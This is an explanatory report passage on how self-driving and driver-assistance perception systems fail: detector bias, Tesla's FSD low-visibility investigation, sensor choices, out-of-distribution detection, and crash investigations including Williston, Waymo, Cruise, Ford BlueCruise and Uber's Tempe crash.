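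The night figures for children are less certain than the daytime ones because the published percentages correspond to only 71 children at night. For a single detector, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points. The age and gender labels are also estimates, because two annotators judged them from appearance. The annotators agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes.

By day, the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate. At night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men, a significant difference for six of the eight detectors. The figures do not show whether height, clothing or distance from the camera explains the gap.

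Studies conflict on whether detectors do worse on people with darker skin. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that they did in BDD100K. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li and colleagues, also reported that detectors did worse on darker-skinned people, by about 7.5 points, and newspapers repeated that figure. The later version, which also used BDD100K for skin tone, reports average miss rates of 30.2 percent for lighter skin and 29.7 percent for darker skin. Three of the four general detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often.

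Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. The 2019 study measured average precision, which also depends on false alarms, while the later one counted missed people. Li and colleagues object that the earlier work used one dataset and only two detectors. But their skin-tone results also come from one dataset, with 789 darker-skinned people. About 119 of them appeared at night, and the detector YOLOX missed three of those, so a few more or fewer misses would change the result noticeably.

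The evidence that detectors perform worse on children is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they perform worse on some skin tones. None of these studies tested detectors used in commercial self-driving cars, whose training data may contain more children and more night driving.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A car with poor perception can still be safe if it detects the problem and slows down, or warns a driver in time. US regulators are examining whether Tesla's cars do this.

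Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. It relies only on cameras to detect the road and other road users. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software intended to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD system on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. About 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

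By March 2026 the count had grown to nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

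The document describes both a perception failure, losing the vehicle ahead, and a failure to detect that perception had become unreliable. The second failure leaves the driver without time to make up for the first. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 60 metres in two seconds, and a driver who needs a second and a half to react has only 15 of those metres left for braking.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. It also believed the crash count might be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that made such crashes hard to identify consistently.

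On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers 3,203,754 vehicles. It is also examining six more incidents that may be related. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this stage as often the last before a recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

The latest published step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July that gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, and how often each version gave a false alarm or missed a real problem. These questions show that NHTSA considers too little training data a possible cause, but they don't establish that Tesla used too little.

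NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asks about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. A higher threshold for alerts annoys drivers less but leaves more dangerous moments without a warning, which is the same trade-off a detector has.

The nine crashes do not give a crash rate. The letter includes a request for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but not for how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the system crashes more often in such conditions than human drivers do.

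### Are cameras enough?

The investigation has intensified an old dispute over whether a self-driving car needs radar or lidar as well as cameras. Jalopnik quotes two arguments for cameras alone from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. He argues that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same. He also says Tesla's cameras became so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that radar added more error than useful information.

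The second argument is more specific, and an example shows when it could be right. Suppose a car brakes whenever either its cameras or its radar report an obstacle. In clear weather the cameras miss 1 obstacle in 100 and the radar misses 10 in 100. If the misses are independent, adding radar reduces missed obstacles to 1 in 1,000. But if the cameras cause one false alarm per 1,000 miles and the radar causes five, adding radar also raises false alarms from one to six. A driver would notice the needless braking much more often than the rare obstacle that the cameras missed and the radar caught.

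Adding radar helps more in fog. If the cameras miss 40 obstacles in 100 and the radar still misses 10, the two together miss only 4. Musk's claim could therefore be right for average driving but wrong in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. A better rule than "brake if either reports something" would give the radar more weight when the cameras work poorly, but the car would have to recognise when that happens.

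The argument that cars can rely on cameras because humans rely on eyesight has a similar requirement. Human drivers also see badly in fog, and careful ones slow down. A camera-only car could do the same if it reliably noticed how far it could see. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or detected it too late.

Cameras also cost less than lidar. According to Wang and colleagues, a 64-beam lidar of the kind used for KITTI cost about 75,000 dollars in 2020. A cheaper sensor set lets a company sell more cars and collect more recordings of rare events. In a post that NHTSA reprints, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. Tesla says FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation "no matter how rare".

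The conclusion does not follow from the mileage, because even though the fleet will meet many rare situations, Tesla still has to find them in the recordings and label them correctly. This is especially hard for obstacles hidden by fog or glare, because the recordings come from the same cameras that missed them. Images taken as the car gets closer may show the obstacle, and radar or lidar would provide an independent check.

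The best argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail in different conditions. Sun glare that saturates a camera does not affect radar. Dense fog weakens lidar returns considerably, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's reliability when it says that the conditions which troubled Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* points out that radar can pick up reflections and misinterpret objects, and that the software has to combine it carefully with the other sensors.

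In April 2025 Tesla said that "direct photon-counting", a remedy that keeps the camera-only design, eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If this means that the software reads the raw sensor values before ordinary image processing discards detail, it could help with glare and darkness. It could not restore detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum value, or contrast that fog has removed. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Musk has since conceded that the cameras do not work optimally in the dark, and that he gave small animals on dark roads as an example.

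So far, the public evidence favours using several sensor types in poor visibility, based on the physics and the tests by Dong and colleagues. The nine Tesla crashes show that a camera-only system can fail without giving adequate warning, but there is no matching group of cars with radar in the same conditions, so the evidence does not show how many crashes using several sensor types would prevent.

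Tesla may hold better evidence. NHTSA has requested the company's tests in reduced visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone, and all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document is not public, and Playtech cautions that the title could be literal or ironic, or could refer to one narrow technical case.

Adding sensors would not solve the problem of unfamiliar places. The detector whose score fell by half between Karlsruhe and Waymo's cities already used lidar. It measured distances correctly but got the cars' sizes wrong.

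## What happens when an obstacle matches nothing the system has learned?

The detectors that Wang and colleagues moved between countries got the size of cars wrong, but they had been trained to detect cars. A detector may have no class for a fallen ladder, a loose wheel or a chain across a driveway. A self-driving car can avoid such an object without identifying it, as long as it registers that something solid is in the way, but many detectors report only objects that fit one of their classes.

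### Why a fixed list forces a wrong answer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class it knows. Suppose the classes are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and an object gets scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The results are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

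Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier whose only classes are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist will divide the full probability among those three even when the object is a ladder.

Many detectors therefore include a "background" class, or compute each class's probability separately so that all of them can be low. The ladder can then get a low score for every object class, and the detector discards its box. This avoids mislabelling the ladder but leaves it off the list of objects that the tracker, forecaster and planner receive. Training encourages this error because it treats unlabelled objects as background.

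Mislabelling an obstacle can be less harmful than failing to detect it. If the detector labels a mattress as a vehicle, the car will probably still brake for it. But the system also uses the label to predict how the object will move, so a wrong or vague label can make the prediction wrong. This happened with the pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom a test car's software at times labelled "other".

### Measuring how weak the evidence is

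If a second object gets scores of 1, −2 and −3, each 3 lower than before, every term in the softmax calculation shrinks by the same factor, e³ or about 20, which cancels in the division. The probabilities are again 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, because they measure only how well each class fits compared with the others.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It is minus the natural logarithm of the summed exponentials:

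E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

| | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 1, 0 | 1, −2, −3 |
| Highest probability | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sum of exponentials | 58.3 | 2.90 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −1.07 |

A higher energy means weaker evidence for all the known classes together. With a threshold of −2, for example, the software would accept the first object as a vehicle and flag the second as unfamiliar. This is a simple form of out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that are unlike the training data. The energy test works with an existing classifier without retraining.

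*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score for this purpose and tested it on a classifier of small photographs. Each threshold was set to wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar images. On average across six sets of unfamiliar images, the highest softmax probability accepted 51 percent as familiar, while the energy score accepted 33 percent. That is a clear improvement, but the energy score still missed a third of the unfamiliar images, and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would be far too high for a car that checks many objects every second.

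The energy score also has a theoretical weakness, because the usual training loss does not directly require familiar objects to have low energy. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to every class score changes the energy but not the loss. Familiar objects often do have low energy in practice, and engineers can strengthen this pattern by training on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, but the next unknown object may not resemble those images.

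An unknown object can also produce high scores if it shares features with a known one. For example, a life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van may score highly as a cyclist because it shows wheels, a helmet and a rider. A child in a bulky costume may produce low scores despite being a pedestrian. Other methods measure how far an object's internal representation lies from those of the training examples, or train several networks and check whether they disagree. These methods can also mistake a rare example of a known class for something new.

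### Looking for strange pixels

A method that scores only detected objects may miss a ladder if the detector draws no box around it. Anomaly segmentation avoids this by scoring every pixel in the image by how different it looks from the known classes. A cluster of high scores on the road surface then marks a possible obstacle, whatever its shape.

Methods that flag unfamiliar pixels tend to produce false alarms along the edges of ordinary things. A pixel on the border between a kerb and the road contains both, so it fits neither class well. Shadows, tar repairs and puddles can also look unusual. Engineers can filter out thin lines and isolated pixels, but this may also remove distant debris that covers only a few pixels.

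Researchers commonly report the false-alarm rate at a threshold that finds 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. A low rate can be misleading, because 1 percent of a two-million-pixel image is about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels. These may do no harm if they are scattered along kerbs, but if they were clustered they would form a patch about 140 pixels square, which the planner could treat as an obstacle.

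Counting pixels also gives more weight to large, close objects. Suppose an image contains a sofa that fills 10,000 pixels and a distant tyre that fills 100. A method that marks the whole sofa and misses the tyre still finds 99 percent of the anomalous pixels, but a driver would want to know that it found only one of the two obstacles.

### Marking space as filled

An occupancy grid can detect an obstacle without identifying it. The software divides the space around the car into cells, often a few tens of centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid.

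A lidar return from inside a cell is evidence that the cell is filled, whether the pulse hit a car or an unlabelled ladder, and a pulse that passes through is evidence that the cell is empty. The software can combine this evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose a cell starts at even odds of being filled, each return multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each pulse that passes through multiplies them by 2/3. After three returns, the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93 percent. If two pulses then pass through, the odds fall to about 5.6 to 1, or 85 percent.

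Thin objects are harder to detect. If a lidar's rows of pulses are 0.4 degrees apart, they are 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres. The chance that a row hits a level chain 2 centimetres thick at that distance is about one in seven, ignoring the width of the beam. At 5 metres the chance is more than half, but the car has much less room to stop. The pulses that pass above and below the chain also count as evidence that the cell containing it is empty.

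The grid also fills with things that a car could safely drive through. Steam from a manhole, exhaust, wet leaves and a drifting plastic bag can all return lidar pulses. A car that brakes for every filled cell will brake for these. To ignore some filled cells, it has to estimate which objects matter, and that estimate may again depend on what it learned from recordings. A network that predicts occupancy from camera images depends on recordings at an even earlier step, because it has to learn what filled space looks like.

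### Why false alarms matter

A car that checks for obstacles ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the car will have more than three false alarms an hour. For it to have only one every 1,000 hours of driving, false alarms would have to fall to one in 36 million checks.

Waiting for several alarms in a row removes many random errors, but successive errors are not independent, because a confusing shadow is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting also delays the car's response. At 72 miles an hour, a car that requires four more checks, a tenth of a second apart, travels another 13 metres before it acts.

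Real obstacles are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose a car meets one dangerous unknown object every 10,000 kilometres, detects 95 percent of them, and raises one false alarm every 100 kilometres. Over 10,000 kilometres it averages 100 false alarms and 0.95 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

When a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. If the first car brakes to a stop and the next driver is following one second behind but needs a second and a half to react, the cars will collide even if their brakes are equally good. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes an investigation of 258 vehicles from Zoox, a developer of driverless taxis, after unexpected sudden braking led to rear-end collisions. The agency counted four crashes.

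Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking have had similar trouble. More than 80 drivers of recent Nissan Rogues complained to regulators that the system had braked when it should not have, and ten of them said the road ahead was clear (Carrier Management, 2019). The complaints were unconfirmed, but they show why manufacturers hesitate to let a weak signal trigger the brakes.

As a compromise, a car can slow gently for an unidentified shape while it collects more data, and brake fully only when several sensors agree. This works if the car detects the obstacle early. In several of the crashes below, the car detected it less than half a second before impact, or not at all.

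### The trailer at Williston

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of an oncoming Tesla Model S. The car drove under the lorry's trailer at 74 miles an hour. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, who was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and controlling speed. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he had to supervise it.

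The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the probable cause of accidents, examined the car's data. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car had identified the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. In the last 95 seconds before the collision, the car detected no vehicle ahead, gave no collision warning and did not brake.

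The system could brake for an object in its path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. Requiring both detections reduces false alarms, but the rule then fails if either sensor misses the object. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of unclassified obstacles, the rule misses 19 percent.

The investigators could not establish which sensor failed at Williston, because the images they recovered from the car did not show the crash. They concluded, however, that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. It looked for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, which it would normally see from behind. A lorry was a known kind of vehicle, but the system was not built to recognise the side of its trailer. The record does not show how many side views of trailers the training data contained.

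This limit was common at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and up to the 2016 model year, none had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. In the agency's track tests, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system had no defect because it had performed as designed.

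The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The agency also found that Tesla's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for.

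### Waymo's pole, gates and chains

A driverless car has no driver to react when the system misses an obstacle. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles.

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

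- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system assigned the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which would help a car to drive through leaves but stop for a post. If so, the software detected the pole but misjudged how much harm hitting it would do. This perception error differs from failing to detect the pole or having no class for it.

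The cause field in the filing is blank, so the role of training data can only be inferred. Utility poles are common in street recordings, but nearly all stand beyond a kerb, where cars don't normally drive. A model could therefore have been trained on thousands of poles but few that a car was about to hit. The filing is equally consistent with an error in setting the score that had nothing to do with training data.

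The map made the error more dangerous because it lacked a hard edge in the right place, which would have given the planner another signal to avoid the pole. A post on the Safe Autonomy blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the combination of a pullover and a pole in a supposedly safe area exposed the fault. It also questions how a low damage score for utility poles passed peer review, simulation and road testing. These checks may have missed the problem because each of the four conditions is harmless alone, so a test has to combine them to reveal it.

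The second recall concerned barriers that are thin or partly open. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. It later asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo reported nine more. The 16 collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024 and caused no injuries.

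Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded to the detection. This wording leaves open whether perception missed the barriers or the planner failed to avoid barriers that perception had found. A chain can fall between rows of lidar pulses, as in the earlier example, but Waymo does not report that this happened. Waymo writes that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation.

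NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing both recalls. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) notes that the agency had earlier said several incidents involved "clearly visible objects". Whether a person can see an object is a poor guide to whether the software will detect it. A human driver understands what a chain between two posts is for, even if little of it is visible. The software needs either a class for such barriers or a reliable way to detect thin objects.

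### A person under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles the following month. It told NHTSA that the car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic, but here it should have kept the car still.

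Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that a camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The perception software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so this evidence of a person did not reach the part of the software that chose to move the car.

The software had a "pedestrian" class and had been tracking the woman before the crash. A pair of legs beside a wheel looks very different from the standing and walking people common in street recordings. A shortage of such examples could explain why the software did not maintain the detection, though neither finding proves it.

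The decision to pull over was a separate error, similar to that of a classifier with too few classes. The software had to classify the crash as one of the kinds of collision its designers had provided for, and the kind it chose triggered a harmful response. If the car had been programmed to stay put whenever it lost track of a person nearby, it would not have needed to identify the legs. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, but for a driverless taxi this is usually much less harmful than emergency braking at motorway speed.

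### Familiar vehicles that did not trigger the brakes

Other crashes involved stationary vehicles, which are common and familiar obstacles. The difficulty is partly with radar, which measures how fast an object approaches. When a car travels at 72 miles an hour, a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge ahead all approach it at 72 miles an hour. A moving vehicle stands out because it approaches at a different speed. Koopman told Carrier Management that the radars typical of cars with automatic braking cannot distinguish very well between a sign and a stopped vehicle.

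On 22 January 2018, on a motorway in Culver City, California, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked diagonally across its lane with emergency lights on. Nobody was injured. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 miles an hour. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes to go around the fire engine. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80.

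The car detected a stationary object in its path only 0.49 seconds before impact and warned the driver. It did not brake, and it hit the fire engine at about 31 miles an hour.

Three seconds before the crash, the fire engine was roughly 35 metres away. A car travelling at 21 miles an hour can stop in about 5 metres once its brakes are fully on, so prompt detection would have left ample room to stop. When the warning came, less than 7 metres remained.

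Tesla told the investigators that automatic braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. The rear corner of a fire engine parked at an angle may be one of those shapes, but the investigation could not confirm that this was the reason because the camera data were not available. The vehicle in front also changed lanes suddenly, which left the system little time to assess what had been hidden.

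The agency's finding on cause again concerned the driver. According to the Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019), the agency cited his lack of response to the fire engine, due to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot; his use of the system against Tesla's guidance; and an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. During 29 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds.

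Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night in early 2024, killing three people. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode, and neither braked. In San Antonio on 24 February, one travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. In Philadelphia on 3 March, the other hit a stopped Hyundai at about 72 miles an hour and pushed it into a Toyota in front.

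The Philadelphia car recorded more detailed data. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its software combined camera and radar data and gave each detection a confidence level from 0 to 5. Only level 5 was enough for emergency braking.

| Time before impact | Vehicle registered ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle, 71 m away | 0 |
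| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle, 15 m away | 0 |
| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle, 8 m away | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. In the second when the software registered no vehicle ahead, the gap between the Ford and the Hyundai shrank from about 51 metres to 19. A stored camera image taken a second before impact shows a vehicle in the lane, but the camera software reported no threat. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

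The record covers only the vehicle that the software took to be directly ahead in the same lane. The Hyundai stood to the left of the lane on a bend, so the software might have picked up some sign of it earlier without placing it in the Ford's path. Either way, the software failed to establish that an ordinary car was blocking the road.

Ford's design was a second reason the cars did not brake. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a detected vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because objects such as signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles at long range, and braking suddenly for them would endanger the traffic behind. Both cars were above that speed, so the cruise control would not have slowed them even with perfect detection. Only emergency braking could have responded, and it needed the highest confidence.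 The owner's manual included a warning that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

Ford told the investigators it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in such conditions. The agency agreed that the crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities. The car had done well in standard tests, but the tests with a stopped vehicle only covered speeds up to about 50 miles an hour.

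The drivers had not been watching the road properly either. In San Antonio, the driver looked ahead for about one of the last five seconds and mainly at the car's central screen for the rest. In Philadelphia, the driver had an estimated blood alcohol content of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and was probably using a phone held in front of her. The monitoring camera classed her as attentive because her eyes pointed forward. She was also driving 27 miles an hour over the roadworks speed limit.

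NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and linked both failures to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to its speed-limiting system. Even when switched on, that system would have allowed cruising at up to 20 miles an hour above the limit. NTSB did not list the car's failure to detect the Hyundai in time as a contributing factor, although the recorded data document this failure much more fully than the one in San Antonio. Statements of probable cause are therefore an unreliable way to count perception failures, especially at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to catch them.

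A US rule due to take effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require automatic braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, including at night, and to activate at speeds up to about 90. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 miles an hour would hit at about 39 if it began braking at the point where a car at 62 would have to brake to avoid a collision. In the crash study that the agency cites, this reduction in impact speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Manufacturers will have to meet the rule without making cars brake unnecessarily for signs and bridges.

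## Which crashes followed a wrong prediction of another road user?

Emergency braking handles obstacles already in a car's path. The car must also predict who is about to enter that path, and if the prediction is wrong, it can hit someone it detected early enough to avoid. The best-documented example is the 2018 crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The public record of later crashes consists mainly of short recall filings.

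### Tempe: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was testing the car. Uber's software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point.

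NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted the paths of detected objects. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then assigned it a goal typical of that class and place. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along the lane. The software then used the goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to generate possible paths.

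Some rules in this design worked badly together:

- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object classed as "other" got no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still forecast a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

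The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The later entries in the table come from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
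| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres sideways in half a second, which is enough to suggest that they are crossing. Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded this evidence and started again as if the object were standing still.

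Even if the software had kept the object's history, its prediction might still have been wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little history. It still predicted movement along the lane, because it had misclassified the object and assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. When the classification next changed, the software discarded the record of movements that contradicted that goal.

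At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of the woman. This would have been reasonable for a static object, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Three tenths of a second later, the manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency.

The car then did not brake or swerve for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and Uber expected the operator to take over. The car did not alert her when the pause began.

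After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

### How late could a correct forecast have come?

Uber capped automatic deceleration at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). These limits make it possible to estimate when a correct forecast would have been early enough. The following arithmetic ignores delays in the software and brakes.

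At 44.6 miles an hour, the car was travelling at 19.9 metres a second. Full braking took 7/5, or 1.4 seconds, to build up. In that time the car would travel

19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.6 metres

and slow by 5 × 1.4²/2, or 4.9 metres a second, to 15.0. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes another 15.0²/(2 × 7), or 16.1 metres. The total is about 42 metres.

A car travelling at a steady 44.6 miles an hour covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. Uber's car was slowing slightly for a planned right turn, so its recorded speeds put it 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. The software forecast 2.5 seconds before impact that the "bicycle" would continue along the left lane. A correct forecast at that moment would have let the car stop with roughly 5 metres to spare, but each tenth of a second of delay would have used up 2 of those metres.

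The software forecast a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Removing the one-second pause and braking immediately within Uber's limits at the time would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the brakes would have reached full force much sooner, and the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour.

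The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system, which would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

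### Why the operator was the probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a person in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away.

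NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Arizona's transport department had not supervised testing closely enough.

The wrong forecast appears among the findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber did not adequately manage, but not in the statement of probable cause. The omission makes sense for a test car, because developers expect its software to fail sometimes and rely on the operator to prevent harm. But as with the Ford crash in Philadelphia, a count based on statements of probable cause would miss the software's error.

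The crash is also weak evidence of a gap in street-view data. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so Uber's recordings probably contained many people crossing away from crosswalks. The software's designers had not included an explicit goal for such people.

A shortage of similar recordings in the training data could still explain why the class kept changing, since few pedestrians push a bicycle across a wide road at night, but NTSB does not describe that data. It attributes both the wrong class and the wrong forecast to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers, but does not explain how the location affected the class.

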